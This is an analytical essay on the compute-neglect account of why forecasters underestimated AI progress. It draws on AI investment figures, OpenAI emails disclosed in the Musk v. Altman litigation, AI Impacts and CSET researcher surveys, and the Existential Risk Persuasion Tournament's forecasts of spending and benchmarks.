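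Low interest rates are a weaker explanation for the boom in AI investment, because it began while rates were rising at their fastest pace in decades. Rates near zero may have helped AI companies raise money in 2020 and 2021, but the US Federal Reserve began raising its main rate in March 2022 and had taken it above 5% by the middle of 2023, just as chip orders took off.

Ordinary business explains much more of the spending. The five firms were already spending about $150 billion a year before the boom, much of it on cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Even AI chips are often used for work unrelated to leading language models. According to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI, Meta used about half of its AI compute in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The five best-equipped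 AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

This demand helped the laboratories because it had given Google, Amazon and Microsoft the profits, buildings and staff to expand quickly, and because it let the laboratories rent chips that somebody else had paid for. A forecaster who considered only AI companies' earnings would have missed both benefits. By 2026 it was getting harder to separate cloud demand from AI demand. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary cloud services.

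### What could slow the loop

Cash is getting tight even at the largest companies. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald notes that it was negative in the latest quarter for all but Microsoft. The companies can borrow or sell shares, but only if lenders and shareholders share their expectations about returns. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that investors are watching closely for signs that the spending will pay off.

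The sums are also large for the economy. Wachter and Wachter put the five firms' capital expenditure at 1.2% of US GDP in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s, shortly before that industry crashed. (The AI figure is somewhat inflated because it includes what the companies spend abroad.)

Investment also takes time to become computing power. In October, Microsoft cut its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that customers wanted more chips than the industry could supply.

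The leading laboratories will also run out of compute to take over from other users. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute use can grow only as fast as the world's total.

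If the laboratories still wanted to quadruple their compute every year at that point, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure annually, even allowing for cheaper chips. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, or more than a fifth of US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that speedup, compute would still grow, because even a constant budget buys new and better chips every year.

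## What AI companies planned and what outsiders could know

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while forecasters in the XPT were still submitting predictions, and outsiders didn't know the model existed. If secrets like this one caused most forecasting errors, forecasters were wrong more because they lacked relevant information than because they neglected compute.

There is now an unusually good record of what one laboratory, OpenAI, expected. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the case went to trial in 2026. GeekWire, which read more than 200 of the court documents, warns that many are exhibits Musk's side selected to support his claims. OpenAI (2024) answered with its own selection of emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Both sides had reasons to leave things out, but neither was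 trying to prove a point about forecasting.

### How OpenAI's estimate of its budget grew

OpenAI's founders didn't at first believe that compute was decisive. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Three months later Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that the field lacked key ideas. He thought large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people.

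By June 2017 Sutskever thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Large clusters had previously helped laboratories run many small experiments at once, which he considered much less useful. Researchers had recently learned to use hundreds of GPUs for a single experiment, so a laboratory with more chips could now do things that others couldn't.

In July Sutskever asked Musk for money to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He put the cost at no more than $12 million for hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year. He said hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

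Estimates of what OpenAI needed soon grew well beyond these sums. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) reports that in August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for computing worth about $300 million at list prices, mostly to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Later that month Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, estimated that a data centre alone would cost $100 million. In December 2018 Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". By March 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors, Altman had written in a draft announcement that OpenAI needed "many billions of dollars". He explained that investment in compute across the field had grown exponentially, so OpenAI had needed to scale up much faster than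 planned.

The request grew from under $20 million to billions in 20 months, although the first figure covered one year and the last covered several. Both outsiders and the people who would spend the money underestimated how fast budgets would grow.

Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is an average growth of about 2.3-fold a year. The 2026 figure is five times what Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost, though much of it pays for serving customers, which his estimate didn't cover.

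### What was public at the time

Musk's "billions per year" email stayed private until OpenAI published it in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024). But anyone could have learned the main point from OpenAI's 2019 announcement.

| Date | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2017 | Sutskever expects hardware to get ten times faster every year; Altman asks Microsoft for $300 million of computing | Google and Facebook papers on very large experiments |
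| April–May 2018 | Altman plans a company with capped returns for investors | OpenAI's Charter, which anticipates a need for "substantial resources"; its measurements of compute growth |
| December 2018–March 2019 | Musk calls for billions a year; Altman discusses a multi-billion-dollar investment | OpenAI's announcement that it will need billions |
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more | Nothing until January 2023 |
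| Summer 2022 | OpenAI finishes GPT-4 and negotiates with Microsoft over as much as $10 billion | Google's paper on a language model called PaLM (April); press reports of the negotiations (October) |
| April 2023 | Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion on its next model | Press reports of the plan in the same month |

Sutskever made the argument behind the compute-neglect account in the July 2017 email. He wrote that the world was used to the "comparatively leisurely pace of Moore's Law" and wasn't prepared for what faster hardware would bring. His evidence came from results that Google and Facebook had published. Google had used about 100 times the normal amount of compute to design an image classifier automatically, and Facebook had trained a network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. OpenAI published its own data on compute growth ten months after the email.

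The scaling laws were public too. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed in 2017 that error falls predictably as networks get more data, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas for language models in January 2020. Dario Amodei, who worked on the second paper and now runs Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group had measured these trends when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that they would continue even at $10 billion. This is his recollection, and people tend to remember their successful forecasts, but outsiders could have extrapolated from the published formulas.

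By early 2020, a forecaster could have known how fast training compute had been growing, roughly how far a model's error would fall with more of it, and that a leading laboratory wanted to spend billions of dollars. Forecasters who later assumed that compute would grow at the pace of Moore's law were missing public information.

### What really was secret

Some important facts about AI investment became public too late for forecasters to use. GeekWire found that Microsoft's 2021 deal with OpenAI, worth up to $2 billion, stayed undisclosed for almost two years. Forecasters in that period would have thought Microsoft had invested only the $1 billion it announced in 2019. In 2022, Altman told employees that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which would be one of the largest in the field's history. Negotiations started that summer, before ChatGPT existed,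 and were underway while XPT participants were forecasting what companies would spend on AI.

GPT-4 offers a rough way to measure what secrecy cost forecasters. Google had published enough about PaLM to put its training compute at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's. That is threefold growth a year between the two models. Extending it to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a third of the estimate for GPT-4. Extending Moore's law from GPT-3 gives a figure 26 times too low. For this one model, secrecy explains a factor of about three, and ignoring published figures explains the remaining factor of nine. (A growth rate from two models is flimsy, but a forecaster would have had to be very unlucky with it to do as badly as Moore's law.)

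Private information was also little help to people who didn't believe in scaling. Microsoft hosted OpenAI's experiments and could see how quickly OpenAI was using up its computing. But in 2017 it refused Altman's $300 million request, which one executive called a "non-starter" because of the cost. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained in early 2018 that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as a source of "undifferentiated GPUs".

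In his June 2019 email about Google's lead, which appears in Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), Scott admitted he had been wrong to dismiss the leading laboratories while they were competing at games. He changed his mind after Microsoft tried to copy BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design in a paper, but training the model took Microsoft about six months because its infrastructure was inadequate. Scott concluded from this that Microsoft was several years behind in scale. Outsiders could have read the paper but would not have known about his engineers' trouble with it.

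### How companies stopped publishing compute

OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's number of parameters, amount of training data and training compute in its 2020 paper on the model. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld all three, along with the hardware and the training method, citing competition and safety.

The GPT-4 report included a graph of how well OpenAI had predicted the model's final error from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the graph showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers couldn't recover the actual number. OpenAI also predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. Its staff had an advantage over outsiders, who had to guess the results of the small runs, the formula and the size of the large run.

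Companies said more about money as they withheld technical figures. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reports that TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic fundraising presentation a month after the GPT-4 report. Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best of the day, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Forecasters could therefore learn what the next model might cost, even though they could no longer look up how much compute the latest one had used.

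### Estimating compute from outside

Outsiders can estimate a laboratory's computing capacity from its electricity supply by estimating which chips it uses and how much power each needs. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI. Its estimates imply about 1,900 watts per H100's worth of computing at the end of 2023 and 1,100 watts two years later. The figure fell because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

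OpenAI's spending provides a check on Epoch AI's estimates from power, which average just over a million H100 equivalents for 2025. According to media reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. If the equivalent of one H100 rents for $2 an hour, a plausible price for a large customer, that pays for about 900,000 of them running all year.

Other laboratories require more guesswork because they haven't published their power capacity year by year. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, Epoch AI can add up the chips in two known data centres in Memphis. Satellite images also show the fans or cooling towers that remove heat from large data centres, so analysts can estimate how much power a building was designed to use. Total chip sales set an upper limit on how many chips all the laboratories can have between them. Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they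 own huge numbers of chips but don't publish how many their AI laboratories get.

| Laboratory | Estimated capacity, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceX's AI laboratory | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

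Even the low end of OpenAI's interval implies growth much faster than Moore's law since 2023, but outsiders can't work out the size of a training run from any of these figures.

People at AI laboratories know about their own laboratory's computing capacity, but they also have to guess at other laboratories' capacity. In 2017 OpenAI's Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. One of Epoch AI's sources for Anthropic's capacity is an internal OpenAI memo that put it at 1.4 gigawatts.

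### Did insiders forecast better?

The emails contain many predictions specific enough to score, and they don't suggest that insiders could reliably predict the future. But these predictions are a poor sample, since they come mostly from one laboratory and a few people. Insiders also never answered the same questions as the tournament forecasters.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Sutskever, July 2017: deep-learning hardware gets 10 times faster each year for four to five years | Far too high. Peak speed rose 2.5-fold from Nvidia's V100 in 2017 to its A100 in 2020 |
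| Sutskever, July 2017: OpenAI's system beats all humans at one-on-one Dota 2 within a month | Right, or close to it. It beat the world's best players on 11 August |
| Sutskever, July 2017: OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) by the end of August | Wrong. Nobody has solved them |
| Sutskever, July 2017: robotics is completely solved within three years | Wrong |
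| Sutskever, July 2017: within three years AI proves a long-standing theorem and consistently wins programming competitions | Years too early |
| Sutskever, July 2017: convincing chatbots exist within three years | Roughly right |
| Andrej Karpathy, January 2018: only Tesla could give OpenAI funding on Google's scale within a decade | Wrong. Microsoft invested 18 months later |
| Brockman, January 2018: OpenAI is on course to solve safety "in broad strokes" within three years | Wrong |
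| Altman, December 2018: OpenAI can generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot in 2019 (a hope) | Half right. GPT-2 wrote passable prose but was a poor conversationalist |

Outside forecasters mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, whereas Sutskever mostly overestimated it. He correctly predicted the direction of spending and rightly expected more from language than most people did. But he assumed that breakthroughs come from training runs of 7 to 10 days, because he thought researchers lose track of longer experiments. Runs have since grown to months, so he missed a large part of the growth in compute, even though he thought about compute constantly.

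Amodei's forecasts of training costs are a better test because he made them repeatedly and in public. In a 2023 interview that the investment firm a16z later excerpted, he said the most expensive models cost about $100 million. He expected that to rise to around $1 billion in 2024 and "several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025. He said the main reason to expect rapid progress was that people were putting more money in.

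An outsider who started from the same $100 million and applied Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.5-fold a year would have predicted $350 million for 2024 and $1.2 billion for 2025. The largest known run of 2025, Grok 4, used 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $100 million, then after allowing for the fall in computing prices, Grok 4 cost a bit under $1 billion. Unless someone has kept a much larger run secret, the simple extrapolation was close and Amodei's figure was several times too high. His own company, Anthropic, wasn't spending at that pace either. He wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its best-known model of 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

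His later forecasts gave similar numbers but slightly later dates. In spring 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, as The Decoder reported. That summer he expected costs of $10 billion or even $100 billion between 2025 and 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*. By November, in an interview covered by Data Center Dynamics, he expected a few billion in 2025, over $10 billion in 2026, and computer clusters costing $100 billion by 2027. The cluster figure could imply a much lower training cost, because the hardware for a run can cost 20 times as much as the run itself.

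Almost all these people had something to gain from optimism. Sutskever was asking Musk for chips when he predicted AGI within a decade, and Altman was asking for a huge discount when he told Microsoft's chief executive that the Dota project would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Amodei was raising billions for the expensive models he predicted. Karpathy worked for Tesla when he recommended that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla. It was sensible for outsiders to be skeptical of such statements, but they should have doubted the claims about AGI more than the spending plans, since a company that says it needs billions may well raise them.

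Insiders can also be too cautious about money. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could be one or two years away, according to Fortune (2026). But he didn't know how soon revenue would follow, and he was limiting how much computing he bought because even a slight miscalculation could bankrupt the company. By October he had committed Anthropic to the huge computing deals listed in its prospectus.

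## How AI researchers rated compute as a cause of progress

Sutskever and Amodei had obvious professional reasons to think about compute. Most AI researchers work on much smaller projects, and they made many of the forecasts that proved too slow. In surveys between 2016 and 2023, these researchers mostly rated compute at or near the top among the causes of progress. If they had overlooked compute, they should have rated it low.

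### Halving one input at a time

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same five questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For each one, respondents imagined that the field had received half as much of one input over the past decade, then estimated how much less AI capabilities would have progressed. For researcher effort, for example, they imagined 500 researchers instead of 1,000, all of the same quality.

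For the hardware question, by contrast, AI Impacts told respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen 20-fold and asked them to imagine a fivefold fall instead, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. In 2016 the stated period was ten years, so the cost had halved every 2.3 years, close to the trend Epoch AI later measured for GPUs. In 2022 the stated period was "the last n years".

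The table gives the median answers from the 2016 and 2022 editions of AI Impacts' *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Input | Less progress if halved, 2016 | Less progress if halved, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in hardware costs | 50% | 60% |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | 40% | 35% |
| Researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

Hardware tied with algorithms in 2016 and came first on its own in 2022. Only 59 to 71 people answered each question in 2016, and they tended to give round numbers, so a ten-point change could easily be due to chance.

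The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) charts the answers without listing the medians. Respondents again rated cheaper computing as having the largest effect, while algorithms had dropped to the bottom alongside researcher effort. Grace and colleagues thought the answers were still fairly even across inputs, and that this "cuts against a common narrative" in which cheap computing is the dominant driver. The 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) keeps the finding about computing but omits that remark. Both versions mention suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%. An answer of 100% means that halving a single input would have stopped AI progress completely, so some respondents probably misunderstood the question.

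The questions also don't compare like with like. If hardware costs fall fivefold instead of 20-fold, computing ends up four times as expensive, whereas the funding question only halves the budget. Suppose halving the budget costs 35% of progress, the median answer in 2022. Halving it twice then costs 58% by the same rule (1 − 0.65²), almost exactly what respondents said about hardware. In 2016 the same calculation gives 64%, which is more than the 50% they gave for hardware. Researchers therefore seem to have valued money at least as highly as cheap chips, once the size of the cut is the same. (Funding also pays for people and data, so this is a rough comparison.)

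A bigger problem is that making computing four times as expensive is a tiny change next to the growth that actually took place. If progress rises with the logarithm of training compute, then:

> share of progress lost = log 4 ÷ log (growth in training compute over the period)

Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year, which compounds to about 17-million-fold over a decade. Dividing the final amount by four removes only 8% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, a delay of about ten months. With a fixed budget, compute would have grown only 20-fold, and the same cut would remove 46%. The median answers of 50% and 60% are much closer to 46% than to 8%.

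This could mean that researchers assumed fixed budgets. But someone who read "half as far" and wrote down roughly half would have given the same answer. Others may have thought that deep learning would never have caught on if chips had stayed expensive. The result is suggestive, but too ambiguous to be strong evidence.

Researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, it moved up to 2047. Researchers had already rated cheaper hardware highest as a cause of progress in 2022, so they probably didn't change their forecast because they discovered that compute matters. They may have learned that companies would buy more of it, or that it achieved more than they had thought.

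### The past decade and the next

In the summer of 2022, while AI Impacts was running its second survey, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities, and most of the others worked in industry. Under 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on CSET's contact list responded, and researchers with strong opinions about compute may have been more likely to do so.

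CSET asked respondents how much they agreed that AI progress over the past decade resulted from each of five factors, then asked the same about the next decade.

| Factor | Strongly agree, past decade | Strongly agree, next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
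| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents rated each factor separately and could strongly agree with all five, so the 59% is not the share of researchers who considered compute the main driver. The figures for the past decade add up to 202%, which means the average respondent strongly agreed with about two factors. Compute still ranked first, 12 percentage points ahead of data.

In the ratings for the next decade, compute fell to fourth place and algorithms rose from last to first. These were the only two statistically significant changes. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them strongly agreed that compute had driven past progress but did not strongly agree that it would drive future progress. These researchers recognized compute's past role but expected it to shrink.

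Gelles and colleagues did not ask respondents why. Some may have thought companies couldn't keep paying for more compute, as Micah Musser, who worked on the survey, and Andrew Lohn had argued a few months earlier. If so, they expected too little growth in compute, as the compute-neglect account says. Others may have expected compute to keep growing but to produce less progress, or doubted that scaling alone could lead to general intelligence.

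In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, respondents already ranked some algorithmic approaches highest among likely contributors to human-level AI, ahead of computing hardware, according to Gelles and colleagues.

More than four years into that next decade, compute's role hasn't obviously shrunk. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute contributes 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, which matches the survey figure only by coincidence. But some estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as sixfold a year, and at that rate algorithms would contribute slightly more than compute. Researchers who expected algorithms to matter more could still be right, even if they were wrong about how much compute would grow.

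The answers about "support for AI projects" are a bit odd in hindsight. Slightly more respondents strongly agreed that support would drive progress in the next decade than in the last, yet far fewer said the same of compute, where much of the money went. The slight increase may be due to chance, and respondents may have been thinking of grants and institutional backing rather than billion-dollar investments.

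The CSET survey is good evidence that researchers thought compute was important, but it provides almost no evidence of how fast they expected compute to grow. A respondent could strongly agree that compute drove progress and still believe that it grew at the pace of Moore's law.

### Why researchers wanted talent more than compute

CSET's best-known finding seems to suggest the opposite. Asked about the project that was their biggest contribution to their field, 90% of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their current budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, while a fifth would first buy compute.

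AI Impacts had found researcher effort to be the least important of its five inputs that same summer. The two results are compatible because AI Impacts' finding concerns the whole field, while the talent rating concerns individual projects. If half of all AI researchers had never entered the field, the other half would have made many of the same discoveries later. But a single project that loses its best researcher may fail. When CSET asked about the field as a whole, "more researchers" also did poorly, with 32% strongly agreeing that it had driven progress. Talent's high rating is therefore weak evidence about why AI as a whole advanced.

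Researchers also choose projects to suit the computers they have. One respondent told CSET, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". This person might truthfully report that compute never held up their work, even though it determined which projects they chose. In the survey, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Respondents rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

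Respondents whose most demanding projects had taken more GPU-hours (hours of use of one chip) worried more about having enough compute to contribute to future research, and had changed their plans more often because of shortages. According to CSET's own report on the survey, they also more often made compute their top spending priority. They were more likely to agree that compute had driven the past decade's progress and would drive the next decade's. These differences could arise because heavy users know more about what compute can do, or because people who already thought compute was important chose work that needs it. Gelles and colleagues suspect at least some self-selection.

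Even the heavy users in the survey probably used far less compute than frontier projects. CSET's highest category was "more than 500,000" GPU-hours, and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the one below when they compared levels of concern. Training GPT-4 on A100 chips at 30% of their peak speed would take about 60 million GPU-hours, so the top category starts at less than 1% of that. Industry researchers did not report using meaningfully more GPU-hours than academics, which would be very surprising if the sample included many people from OpenAI or Google's largest projects.

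Forecasts of leading models depend on what a few dozen people at a few companies do with enormous budgets. The typical respondent knew a lot about AI but had no more experience with such budgets than an outsider. Gelles and colleagues note that large general-purpose models are an exception to their finding, because compute shortages hold back work on them.

### A survey that showed researchers the trend

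*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) did ask about growth in compute. It surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Respondents saw OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute and were asked how likely the trend was to continue for five years and for ten. Their combined forecast gave the trend a better than 75% chance of lasting ten years.

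Taken literally, that is a huge overestimate. Ten years of that trend would multiply compute by about 20 billion. Lohn and Musser calculate that the largest training run would cost as much as annual US GDP by around 2026, two years before the decade ended. Respondents almost certainly did not do this calculation. They may have meant only that compute would keep growing exponentially at some rate.

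Either way, the researchers did not default to Moore's law when they had the chart in front of them. Growth then slowed, so the compute path they assumed was, if anything, too high. This fits poorly with the anchoring version of the compute-neglect account, but the chart may largely explain their answers. A researcher who had never seen it might have assumed much slower growth, and the survey had no comparison group that answered without it.

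Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited computing resources. About 51% of respondents said progress would at least double in speed, so nearly half expected a smaller effect. The main risk for this second group was underestimating what compute could do. Expecting larger compute budgets, however large, would not have made their forecasts much earlier.

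The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% within 50. Respondents made these forecasts before they reached the page with OpenAI's chart, so it is unclear whether seeing the chart would have changed their answers.

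## What forecasters predicted about compute and about capabilities

Unlike any of the surveys of researchers, one large forecasting tournament asked participants to predict spending in dollars. It also asked how well AI would do on particular tests. If compute neglect explains why forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, the people who underestimated spending should also be the ones who underestimated the test scores.

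### The cost of the largest run

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They argued in writing within teams and could revise their forecasts until the end of October. One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

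Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question about compute. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million. Their medians doubled every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050, or grew about 9% a year, which implies a cost of roughly $300 million in 2050.

GPT-4 had already cost more than $35 million. OpenAI finished training it two months before the tournament closed, for $40 million, or about twice that at cloud rental prices. The question covered unreleased models, as GPT-4 then was, but Hadshar couldn't tell whether forecasters had realized this.

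The 2024 forecast was close if judged by Llama 3.1, but about eight times too low if Grok 3 counts as a 2024 run. Llama 3.1 used 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4, on chips that did about twice as much work per dollar, so it also cost around $40 million by the lower measure. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, but xAI probably did most of the training in 2024. It used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, so even if computing had become three times cheaper, it would have cost nearly $300 million by the same measure.

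The superforecasters' long-range forecast was much worse. By the same calculation, Grok 4 cost a little over $300 million in 2025, so spending reached their median forecast for 2050 about 25 years early.

Superforecasters also expected chips to improve slowly. Their medians for the price of computing halved every 4.1 years, compared with 1.7 to 2.5 years in recent measurements. Nobody asked them to combine the two forecasts, but together the medians imply a doubling time for training compute of:

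> 1 ÷ (1/8.4 + 1/4.1) ≈ 2.8 years

The superforecasters' medians imply that training compute will grow about 700-fold between 2024 and 2050, which would take about four years at fivefold annual growth. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would give about 8,000-fold growth over the same period. Anchoring on Moore's law therefore can't explain compute forecasts this low.

Participants also forecast how much less compute it would take to train an image classifier, which gives a rough rate of algorithmic progress.

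| Growth per year | Superforecasters' medians | Measured | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.09-fold | 3.5-fold | 57% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.18-fold | 1.49-fold | 11% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.54-fold | 3-fold | 32% |
| Effective compute | 2.0-fold | 15.6-fold | 100% |

Spending accounts for the largest share of the error, again calculated using logarithms, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. The forecasts for spending and chips are averages up to 2050, and no sensible person expects spending to grow 3.5-fold a year for 26 years. The forecast for algorithms also covers only one old image benchmark, while the measured rate is for AI in general.

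### Why the spending forecasts were low

Several teams believed that the largest training runs cost about $10 million and had for years. One wrote that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, and PaLM, from 2022, were "on the same ballpark" in cost. Another calculated that if OpenAI's 2018 trend had continued, the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

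A forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024, starting from $10 million, implies that spending would grow about 1.75-fold a year. The forecasters therefore expected spending to grow, but too slowly. If they had known that GPT-4 cost $40 million and had applied the same 3.5-fold multiplier, they would have forecast $140 million, so some of the 2024 error came from OpenAI's secrecy.

Other teams argued that funding would shrink. One wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over" and cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Another suggested that companies had been spending for status and would start spending more sensibly.

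Some forecasters expected a shortage of data to hold spending down. DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team concluded that near-term models would be smaller and use less compute, and that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and training GPT-4 took about 35 times as much.

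Some teams also argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would let developers spend less, and one expected costs to level off or even fall after 2030 as a result. Unlike the fixed-budget forecast, this argument holds the desired model constant and lets the budget shrink. In practice, companies used the savings to train bigger models. The argument would make sense if they had wanted one particular model as cheaply as possible.

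A few participants did expect AI's results to attract more investment. Members of one team wrote that AI's growing value would increase spending, but they were defending higher forecasts than most of their teammates gave, and the team's median for 2024 was just $25 million. Others correctly pointed to competition between companies "with deep pockets".

Some forecasters used old data on chip prices. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had done so. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the organisers cited in the question, so they predicted future prices that were worse than those chips had already achieved. Hadshar reports no similar admission about forecasts of spending.

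### The same tournament's benchmark forecasts

The capability questions included the language benchmarks MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Participants also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

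| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same tournament's superforecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies, so general caution about technology doesn't explain these results. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

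The difference between the two groups fits the compute-neglect account. Experts forecast higher spending than superforecasters did and gave higher probabilities for all four AI results. The experts' initial spending forecasts for 2030 were much higher still, and lowering them after discussion made them less accurate. But this compares only two groups, which differed in many other ways. It also mixes experts from different fields, because only five or six AI specialists answered the compute questions and Hadshar had to pool them with other experts.

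A better test would check whether the individuals with the lowest spending forecasts also gave the lowest probabilities to the benchmark results. Nobody appears to have published one. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views about long-run risks, but it didn't report a comparison between errors on spending and errors on capabilities.

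Even with the individual data, the test would be weak, because with 32 people a correlation has to be at least 0.35 to be statistically significant. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because someone who is generally excited about AI may give high numbers for everything without deriving one from another.

The superforecasters' medians allowed for a training run on GPT-4's scale by the end of 2024. At their median price for computing, $35 million buys about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, a result to which the superforecasters gave only a 7.2% probability. They seem to have underestimated how capable a model trained with that much compute would be, although the medians come from separate questions and perhaps no single forecaster held both views.

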